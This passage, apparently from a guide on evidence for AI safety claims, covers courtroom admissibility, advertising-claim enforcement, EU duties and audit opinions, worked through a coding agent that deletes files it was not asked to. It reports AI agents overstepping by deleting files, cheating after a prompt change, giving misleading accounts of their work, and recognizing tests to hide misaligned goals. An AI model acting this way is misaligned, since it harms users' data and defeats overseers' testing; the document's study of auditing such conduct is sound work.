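The federal hearsay rules cover only what a person asserts, which seems to exclude model output, even though it looks like hearsay when offered as proof. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay for this reason. Furman explains that the committee responsible for the evidence rules also thinks hearsay law is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, disagrees and wants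 to use hearsay law to fill what he considers a gap in the rules. His example, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

An audit finding usually contains both output that is conduct and output that is proof of another fact. The agent's commands are conduct. An AI grader's label on the transcript, "stray deletion", is proof of another fact, because it is a model's conclusion about what the agent did. The agent's closing message, "I removed only temporary files", is conduct if the customer complains that it misled them, but proof if the developer uses it to show which files the agent removed.

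The auditor's written report is hearsay if the developer offers it as proof of what it says, so the auditor normally has to testify. Under Rule 703, experts may rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so, but the rule strictly limits how much of it they can show the jury.

### An audit finding under Rule 702

Suppose the customer sues over the missing folder and claims that the developer misrepresented how safe the agent was. The developer calls its auditor, who plans to testify that version 4.2 completed 3,000 runs without a stray deletion, so its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Rule 702 requires the developer to show that the auditor is qualified and that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements (a) to (d).

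**(a) The testimony will help the jury.** It helps on the misrepresentation claim if the developer advertised that rate. It helps much less in deciding what happened to one folder in March. Suppose something other than the agent destroys a folder in 1 task out of 10,000, and the agent does so in just under 1 task out of 1,000. The agent is still about ten times as likely to be the cause of a loss. The customer's lawyer could therefore accept the auditor's figure and argue that it doesn't help the developer.

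**(b) It rests on sufficient facts or data.** The lawyer would ask about the runs that the auditor left out. If another 60 runs crashed and all of them hid a deletion, the failure rate was 2 percent, about twenty times the claimed limit. This worst case is unlikely, but the auditor needs the disk records to rule it out. The lawyer would also ask how many different tasks the 3,000 runs covered and who chose them.

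**(c) It is the product of reliable principles and methods.** In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court listed five factors that can help a judge decide this:

| Factor | What the auditor could offer | What the customer's lawyer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Results from copies of the agent trained to misbehave | Planted misbehavior that was easy to find, or none at all |
| Peer review and publication | Published harness code, with a review by another team | A confidential harness that only the developer's staff have checked |
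| Known or potential error rate | The grader's sensitivity and specificity on these tasks | Error rates measured on a different model or on a few dozen transcripts |
| Standards for carrying out the method | A protocol written before the first run | Changes to the protocol halfway, and official guidance that is voluntary and sets no minimum |
| General acceptance | A textbook calculation of the upper bound | An AI grader, and a model that may recognize tests |

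In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended the judge's duty to technical experts who aren't scientists and let judges decide which of the *Daubert* factors suit the case, so a judge can admit evidence from a method that hasn't been published in a journal. Most AI audits are probably weakest on the error rate. Many developers don't publish one for their graders, and an auditor who answers "95 percent confidence" when asked for it has given the wrong number, because that figure doesn't account for the grader's mistakes.

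**(d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts.** Good runs don't justify every conclusion drawn from them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. An auditor leaves such a gap by testifying that the agent "never" strays, or that it therefore didn't delete this folder. Testing version 4.2 when the customer was running 4.1 also leaves a gap.

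The customer's expert has to meet the same requirements. Suppose the expert repeated the customer's request 100 times on copies of the folder and saw four deletions, which puts the rate for that request at roughly 1 to 10 percent. These 100 runs are more relevant to the dispute than the developer's 3,000. The two results don't contradict each other, because this request may be unusually risky. The developer's lawyer would ask whether the copies matched the original folder and whether the expert chose the number of runs in advance.

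If the judge admits the auditor's testimony, the customer's lawyer can raise every one of these points again in front of the jury.

### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to AI output that an expert uses to reach an opinion. It does not clearly apply if a party offers the output alone, or through a witness who, in Furman's words, "pressed the button" and knows nothing about how the system works. Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap.

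The 2025 text covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, according to testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule* (2026), where the text appears. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the rule would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. The text exempted simple scientific instruments.

The rule would not cover the agent's own commands when those commands are the conduct in dispute, because an ordinary witness can report what an agent did without giving an expert opinion. But it could cover an AI grader's labels. If an engineer testified only that the grader had flagged none of the 3,000 runs, the developer would have to show that the grader was reliable.

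The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, reasoning that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and so should meet the same standard (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

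Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that a computer printout would qualify if judges read the term literally (WLF, 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which is better because it leaves out the output of machines that only store or copy information.

Another objection was that the rule would encourage the evidence it was supposed to control. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defense lawyers, asked the committee to pause, citing the worry that the rule would create a way to admit AI output without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). If Roth is right, as the committee's own reading of Rule 702 suggests, the rule would make such evidence harder to admit,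 though it might still encourage lawyers who hadn't thought of offering it.

Commenters also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for the January 15 hearing, one objection was that nobody had found a case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that AI evidence without experts was already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both sides can be right, because the second group meant all AI, including facial recognition, which police used long before chatbots. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, questioned in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) whether judges would apply the rule consistently.

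#### The May 2026 redraft

The committee rewrote the rule at its meeting on May 7, 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, using a definition from a federal statute, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It spells out the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702. Its biggest change is that the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

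In a draft note, the committee lists what judges should usually consider:

- whether the inputs, including the training data, suit the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
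- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

Most of the committee's advice would be familiar to an AI auditor, but its advice about systems that nobody can explain is difficult to satisfy for language models. It says a judge should usually find that the party offering such a system's output has failed to show a reliable method, though an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and proving a low error rate. Nobody can fully explain why a language model labels a transcript as it does, so the admissibility of an AI grader's labels would depend largely on its validation, and a description of the model's design couldn't make up for an unmeasured error rate.

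#### The rule is on hold

The committee agreed in May that the redraft would need another round of public comment, but decided to hear from technology experts in the fall before starting one. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a group that represents companies and their defense lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to use the fall session to ask whether the rule was needed.

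The committee met in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports no decision on Rule 707 and describes a panel on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. The committee also has a working draft of a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party that challenged an item as an AI fabrication would first need evidence for the accusation, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee hasn't approved that draft either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

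One reason for delay is that few judges have dealt with a deepfake challenge: only 15 of the 931 who answered a survey had, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But the survey asked about photographs, video and audio. Chat transcripts can be forged just by typing, so the survey is weak evidence of how often judges face forged ones.

For now, a party with an AI grader's results should act as though the May redraft were in force. An expert who presents the grader's measured error rate would satisfy the existing rules and probably any future one.

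### Advertising claims in the United States

A developer that never goes to court may still have to justify its claims to a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. A company that tests a claim only after publishing it can break the law even if the claim turns out to be true. In an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff must prove that the claim was false, but the FTC can win by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

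Under an FTC policy statement from the 1980s, how much evidence is adequate depends on the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim about medical advice would therefore need stronger evidence than a claim about restaurant tips. An advertiser that mentions a particular level of proof, as in "tests show", must have at least that much, so a developer that advertises "fewer than 1 stray deletion in 1,000 tasks" would need something like the 3,000 runs before the advertisement appeared.

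#### Workado

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In a complaint announced in April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had told customers that it built the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the detector's model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively.

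Workado could have discovered the gap with an hour's work by testing the detector on ten blog posts. A detector with 98 percent accuracy has about a 98 percent chance of labeling at least nine out of ten texts correctly, while one with 53 percent accuracy has about a 2 percent chance. The 98 percent figure might have been fair for academic abstracts, but Workado sold the detector for other kinds of text, so the figure was evidence for a different claim.

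The FTC finalized its order in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, and it also had to notify customers. Because the company settled, no court tested the 53 percent figure, and an auditor would want to know how many texts it was based on.

#### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up.) Texas's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had given Pieces their patients' data.

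The September 2024 settlement included no fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measurement, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

Texas did not publish a competing measurement, so the settlement doesn't show that the rate was wrong, but such a rate is hard to support. By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination. If checking each summary against the patient's record took five minutes, one clinician would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If clinicians missed a tenth of the severe errors, Pieces would need about 333,000 summaries. An automated grader could be faster, but someone would have to show that it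 almost never misses a severe error.

The definition of "severe" matters just as much. A wrong dose in a summary is a severe error by any standard, but omitting an old allergy might or might not count. The settlement's requirement to publish the definition and the method is therefore a sensible remedy, and much less burdensome than forbidding the claim.

On December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human instructions and warnings involved. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that the memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular method of record-keeping. However, the memo singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's provider stores no prompts or outputs.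 Customers often choose this for good privacy reasons, but they then need their own logs to show what an agent did.

### What the European Union requires

US companies have to substantiate only the safety claims they choose to make, but the European Union requires some developers to evaluate their models regardless of what they advertise. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must try to make the models misbehave and document those attempts. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

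The Act leaves open what counts as a good evaluation. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it commit to three qualities in their model evaluations:

- Internal validity: the result is true of the test itself, and not a product of faulty methods. A harness that can't see a script's deletions fails here.
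- External validity: the result is a reasonable guide to behavior outside the test. Short exercises are a poor guide to overnight jobs on a company's server.
- Reproducibility: others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Signatories must also try to draw out the model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. They must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it could let companies skip independent evaluation exactly when a risk is new and few experts understand it.

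Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act and show the European Commission how it does so.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

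The AI Office has these powers, but the developer runs most of the tests and writes the report, so the quality of the evidence depends on whether the Office has enough qualified staff to find the weak points.

### Evidence for decisions made before any harm

Courts accept some evidence that scientists would not. A jury can decide what happened to one folder based on a disk log and the testimony of two witnesses, even if no one has repeated the event or estimated the error. A judge can also order a party to accept a sample as representative, as in *Concord v. Anthropic*.

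Courts also demand things that journals usually don't. The expert has to answer questions under oath from an opposing lawyer looking for mistakes, and may have to hand over data that a journal's reviewers would never see. The expert must also explain how the general result applies to the specific configuration and dispute, while a scientific paper can report only an average. A publishable audit could therefore fail in court if it tested a different version of the model from the one in dispute.

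Neither standard was designed for deciding whether to release a model. In most civil cases the law treats the two possible mistakes, wrongly making the defendant pay and wrongly leaving the plaintiff uncompensated, as about equally bad. "More likely than not" follows from that. The costs of a mistaken release can be far less balanced. Let p be the probability that a model will cause some serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and D the cost of holding back a model that would have been safe. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Release is the cheaper choice only if:

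p < D / (D + H)

If H and D are equal, the limit is 50 percent, which is the civil standard. If the harm would be 99 times as bad as the delay, the limit is 1 percent. In that case, a developer that released the model because it was "probably safe" would be applying a standard fifty times too lenient. The formula doesn't determine H or D, and people will disagree strongly about both.

The scientific standard can also be too lenient. If testers presume a model is safe, a small test will rarely produce significant evidence of a rare danger. Presuming it is unsafe helps, but the usual 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a model whose risk is exactly at the limit may still be too high if the harm would be irreversible. That 5 percent also can't be used as p in the formula, because it isn't the probability that this model will cause harm.

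Courts can act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. But in a US federal court, anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must usually show that irreparable harm is likely. This is very hard when the failure is rare and the model is unreleased.

The advertising rule comes closer to what a release decision needs. It puts the burden of proof on the company, requires the company to have evidence before it makes a claim, and requires more evidence when a mistake would be worse. But it covers only what companies choose to claim. The European rules don't have this limit, but the Code lets each signatory propose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator can reject a poor justification, yet two companies could present equally sound evaluations of similar models and reach opposite decisions about release.

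## Deciding whether to sign off

An auditor decides whether to sign a statement that a particular claim is supported. This is narrower than the decision developers and regulators make about whether to release a model. Accountants have standard wording for such statements, including for cases where the evidence falls short, and most of it suits AI models.

### Two levels of assurance

The main international standard for opinions on matters other than company accounts is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). It offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of approving a wrong claim to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim was wrong. Applied to the coding agent, the two conclusions would read:

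- Reasonable: "In our opinion, version 4.2 makes stray deletions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks."
- Limited: "Based on the tests we performed, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that version 4.2 makes stray deletions in 1 in 10,000 tasks or more."

An auditor who had read only the developer's 40 clean transcripts could truthfully write the second sentence, even though 40 clean runs are compatible with a rate hundreds of times the limit. ISAE 3000 is meant to prevent such empty statements. It requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and it requires the report to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The standard doesn't set a number of runs, but about 3,000 independent runs seems a sensible minimum for this claim, because that many clean runs would at least rule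 out a rate ten times the limit.

A 95 percent confidence level doesn't by itself give reasonable assurance, because it covers only sampling error and the auditor could also sign a wrong claim if logs were edited, deletions were missed or tasks were unrealistic.

### Four opinions

Auditors call a clean opinion unqualified (ISAE 3000 uses "unmodified"). There are three other kinds, and the choice depends on whether the claim is wrong or merely unproven, and on how much of it the problem affects:

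| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence is sufficient and supports the claim | "In our opinion, version 4.2 makes stray deletions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks." |
| Qualified | There is an important problem, but it affects only part of the claim | "Except for tasks on network drives, which we could not test, in our opinion version 4.2 makes..." |
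| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the error affects most of it | "In our opinion, version 4.2 does not meet the claimed limit." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect most of the claim | "The developer did not give us a full list of runs, so we express no conclusion." |

A disclaimer is not evidence that the claim is false. Apollo Research came close to issuing one when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after less than two weeks with the model.

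If an auditor can't get enough evidence, ISAE 3000 allows only a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, whatever the reason for the gap. A developer that withholds its logs from the auditor, even for an excellent reason, therefore can't get an unqualified conclusion about what they contain.

The auditor also asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. For an AI model, this letter should state that there were no other test runs, that the developer didn't train the model on the test tasks, and that customers get the configuration tested. The auditor has to check that the letter is consistent with the other evidence and that whoever signed it was in a position to know. METR did something similar with GPT-5. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" and reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results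 weren't misleading. Readers couldn't fully judge the answers because METR's public report left out some of the checklist's details and wording. Sato, who answered questions about the report online, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

An accounting firm would probably hire AI specialists to run the tests. ISAE 3000 requires the firm to evaluate their competence and objectivity, and the firm remains fully responsible for the opinion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

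### The minimum evidence for each claim

For each form of claim, the table lists what an auditor should have before giving reasonable assurance, and what to do if an item is missing. It applies the tests from earlier sections, and the standards don't prescribe it.

| Evidence | It has happened | Rate or limit | Comparison | Cause | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | One transcript traced to the configuration | A full log, with a random sample traced | The same for both versions | The same with and without the cause | Refuse |
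| Denominator | Only if luck or a scoring error could explain the example | Every run started, including crashes | Every run of both versions | Every run, and every explanation tried | Refuse |
| Runs | One, plus a rerun if chance could explain it | Enough for the stated limit or margin | Enough to detect a difference that matters | Enough with and without the cause | Narrow |
| Grader checks | A person reads the transcript | Error rates on these tasks and this model | Error rates for each version | Error rates in each condition | Refuse |
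| Second harness | Not needed | Only if the claim covers other software | Needed for models, not for products | Needed if the claim is about the model | Narrow |
| Access | Public product | The configuration in the claim | Equal access to both versions | Control over the suspected cause | Narrow |
| Realism | Not needed | Tasks sampled from real use, and a check for evaluation awareness | The same realistic tasks for both | Varied situations | Narrow |

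Where the table entry is "narrow", the evidence supports a smaller claim. If the tester used one harness, the auditor can sign a claim about that harness. If the tasks were artificial, the auditor can sign a claim about artificial tasks, though few buyers will want that claim.

An auditor should refuse to sign off if the transcripts' provenance is missing, because they might describe any model or none, so even a narrower claim would be unsupported. If the total number of trials is missing, the auditor can sign only a claim that the behavior occurred. A grader whose error rate hasn't been measured is an equally serious problem because it could have missed any number of failures, but the developer can fix this by having people check a sample. The auditor should also refuse to sign a claim about the cause of a behavior if they can't change the suspected cause.

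### The file-deleting agent

Suppose the developer now wants to advertise that version 4.2 makes a stray deletion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The developer uses the definition of a stray deletion from the rewritten claim and gives the auditor a log of 33,300 runs on customers' tasks with no stray deletions.

The auditor draws 60 run numbers at random and traces each transcript to the original log and the configuration. All 60 match. If more than 5 percent of the transcripts had been untraceable, the sample would very probably have included one. The number of runs also matches the developer's computing bills.

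Four of the 33,300 runs crashed before the harness could compare the disks. If a deletion occurred in all four, the rate would be 1.2 in 10,000, above the limit. The auditor has the developer recover the disks, and no files are missing.

The harness finds every changed file, and an AI grader decides whether the user had asked for the change. To test the grader, the auditor plants 1,000 stray deletions among the transcripts, and it catches 900. People read the runs it flagged and find only false alarms. Since the grader misses one real deletion in ten, the developer needs more than the usual 30,000 clean runs:

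3 / (0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 33,300

The developer has exactly that many, but the formula requires independent runs. The log shows 3,330 tasks, each run 10 times. A clean test can't reveal how similar the repeats are, so the auditor uses the records of version 4.1, which did make some stray deletions. These give a correlation of about 0.2 between runs of the same task. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the effective sample size is 33,300 / 2.8, or about 11,900. The upper bound is then:

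3 / (11,900 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600

The developer has therefore shown a limit nearly three times as high as the one it wants to advertise. The answer depends heavily on the correlation, which may have changed between versions:

| Correlation | Effective sample size | Upper bound | Runs needed for 1 in 10,000, at 10 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 1 in 10,000 | 33,300 |
| 0.1 | 17,500 | 1 in 5,300 | 63,000 |
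| 0.2 | 11,900 | 1 in 3,600 | 93,000 |
| 0.5 | 6,100 | 1 in 1,800 | 183,000 |
| 1 | 3,330 | 1 in 1,000 | 333,000 |

The auditor should either ask for about 93,000 runs of this design, with about 9,300 tasks run 10 times each, or narrow the claim. Repeating the original 3,330 tasks would not be enough, because even unlimited repeats would provide only as much evidence as 16,650 independent runs, for an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000. The most efficient solution would have been to run 33,300 different tasks once each.

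The developer may extend the test because the agent would still have to complete all 93,000 runs without a stray deletion. If one occurred, the claim of 1 in 10,000 would fail, but the full set of runs would still support a limit of about 1 in 6,300.

Realism is harder to settle. In 2 percent of the runs, the agent mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. Removing those runs barely changes the bound, but the agent may have suspected a test in others without writing it down. The auditor therefore has the grader check 5,000 randomly chosen tasks from customers' records, and the grader again finds no stray deletions. By itself, that sample supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 1,500 on the rate of stray deletions.

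#### The opinion

The developer decides to narrow the claim to 1 in 3,500. The auditor has strong evidence from the tests and weaker evidence from real use. ISAE 3000 permits separate conclusions at different levels when a claim has several parts, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a model report that combines reasonable and limited assurance. The opinion might read:

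> We give reasonable assurance on the test results. In our opinion, version 4.2 deletes, overwrites or moves a file outside its assigned folder without being asked in fewer than 1 in 3,500 tasks, under test conditions, with the system prompt, tools and permissions that customers receive. The developer ran 3,330 customers' tasks 10 times each, for 33,300 runs, with no stray deletions. We traced a random sample of transcripts and accounted for every run. The grader caught 90 percent of the deletions we planted. Because repeats of a task are partly the same evidence, we treated the runs as equivalent to about 11,900 independent ones. The 1 in 3,500 limit is at 95 percent confidence. The evidence does not support the developer's original claim of 1 in 10,000. We give limited assurance on customers' use. We checked 5,000 randomly chosen customer tasks, and nothing came to our attention that causes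 us to believe that the rate in customers' use is higher. This check was less extensive than our tests, and the assurance is substantially lower. We did not test the agent in other software or against people trying to make it misbehave, and we could not fully rule out that it acts differently when it suspects a test. One customer reports losing a folder in March. We could not establish the cause, and one such loss is compatible with our conclusion. This opinion lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, system prompt, tools or permissions.

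A buyer could accept all of this and still decline to install the agent, because at a rate of 1 in 3,500 tasks, a service that runs a million tasks a day could have about 286 stray deletions daily.

### Joining tests to other evidence

Whether the agent is safe enough for a particular company depends on more than test runs. A safety case is a structured argument that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a company that wants to install the coding agent, the argument might have four steps:

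1. The agent makes stray deletions in fewer than 1 in 3,500 tasks, according to the audit.
2. The company will run the tested version, according to the developer's release records.
3. The company's tasks resemble the tested ones, according to a comparison of the two.
4. The company can restore a lost file within a day, according to a practice drill.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so the doubts add up. Suppose the company puts the chance of error at 5 percent for step 1, 2 percent for step 2, 10 percent for step 3 and 3 percent for step 4. The chance that at least one step is wrong could be as high as 20 percent, and would be about 19 percent if the errors were independent, even though each step looks fairly solid on its own. The best remedy here is to study the company's tasks more closely, since halving the doubt about them helps more than removing all doubt about the version.

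Separate arguments for the same step have the opposite effect. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses both structures. Its case on misalignment (models acting on goals their developer didn't intend) rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Four arguments support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models.

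Arguments that look separate can share a weak point. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR found that the arguments against three of eight routes to catastrophe relied on the same set of alignment tests. If the model recognized those tests, all three arguments would be weaker. An auditor should therefore trace each argument back to its evidence before treating doubts about the arguments as independent.

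### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's series of reviews is the closest thing to a public sign-off on such arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument claim by claim.

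METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, and dropped or downgraded some of its objections because of the answers. It also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding. Anthropic could veto the review, but the only redaction was a minor rewording.

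METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it listed misbehavior that the tests had missed. It also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor asked to sign off before release would not have had that evidence.

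METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, mainly because a survey of 16 employees found nobody who thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given less reassuring answers, so Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question.

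A worse flaw in the survey was that employees could choose no probability lower than "<50% chance" within three months. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, the results would have looked unanimously reassuring.

METR concluded that the risk was very low, but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Auditors may accept a claim while rejecting the developer's evidence for it if they gather enough evidence themselves, but the report has to make clear that they did so. A reader told only that METR agreed would overestimate METR's confidence in the survey.

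#### More access, less public evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". Its stated reason was that some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders should examine it and report their conclusions. A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the drawback of this arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

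The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and had nothing redacted. The automated R&D review went deeper and probably rests on better evidence, but readers can check less of it.

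### What the report has to disclose

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of what readers need to interpret an evaluation. Auditors should state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and report six kinds of context. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for thorough reporting:

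| Context | Average score | What to report for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 | Expertise and previous audits |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | The claim, the configuration and when the result expires |
| How they did it | 1.15 | Tasks, harness, grader errors and the reason for the number of runs |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | What the auditor could see and change, and the time and money available |
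| Integrity | 0.15 | Who chose the auditor, who paid, and on what terms |
| Review | 1.10 | Who checked the report, and how to request corrections |

The reports were weakest on the points that help readers judge whether the auditor was free to find a problem. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator that explained why nobody had reviewed its work could get full marks for review. The scores also predate METR's 2026 reviews, which describe access, redactions and veto rights in some detail.

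The STREAM standard, published in 2025, deals with the test itself in more detail. It was written for chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, and it covers why a test is relevant to the threat, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and how the results affected the developer's decision. Most of this also applies to the coding agent. The two lists work best together, because a developer may be able to silence an auditor even when the test is fully described.

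### When an opinion lapses

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor considers events up to the date of the report. After that, the auditor must respond to newly discovered facts that might have changed the report had they been known at the time, but has no duty to keep checking. If the developer learns in December that its harness never detected deletions on network drives, the auditor must reconsider the opinion. If the developer releases version 4.3, the old opinion remains correct about version 4.2, but customers may keep relying on it even though version 4.2 no longer exists.

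Brundage and colleagues want findings issued with explicit conditions, and want them to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Staufer and colleagues suggest similar triggers, such as substantial fine-tuning or use in a new setting. A change to an agent's system prompt should also trigger a review, because adding one sentence made many more of Vaid's agents cheat.

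Repeating all 93,000 runs after every small change would be excessive. Running 3,000 different tasks with the same grader would have about a 93 percent chance of catching a change that raised the deletion rate to 1 in 1,000. This shorter test would probably miss a smaller increase, so the auditor could renew the opinion only with a looser limit on the deletion rate until the full test was done.

Even a careful review can be out of date when it appears. METR's review of the February report on automated research came out in May and covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable, so a reader could easily have taken METR's agreement with the report as reassurance about Anthropic's best model. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's own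 policy called for an updated analysis when it first gave the model to outside customers, and that those customers got access well before the announcement.

### Is anything signable?

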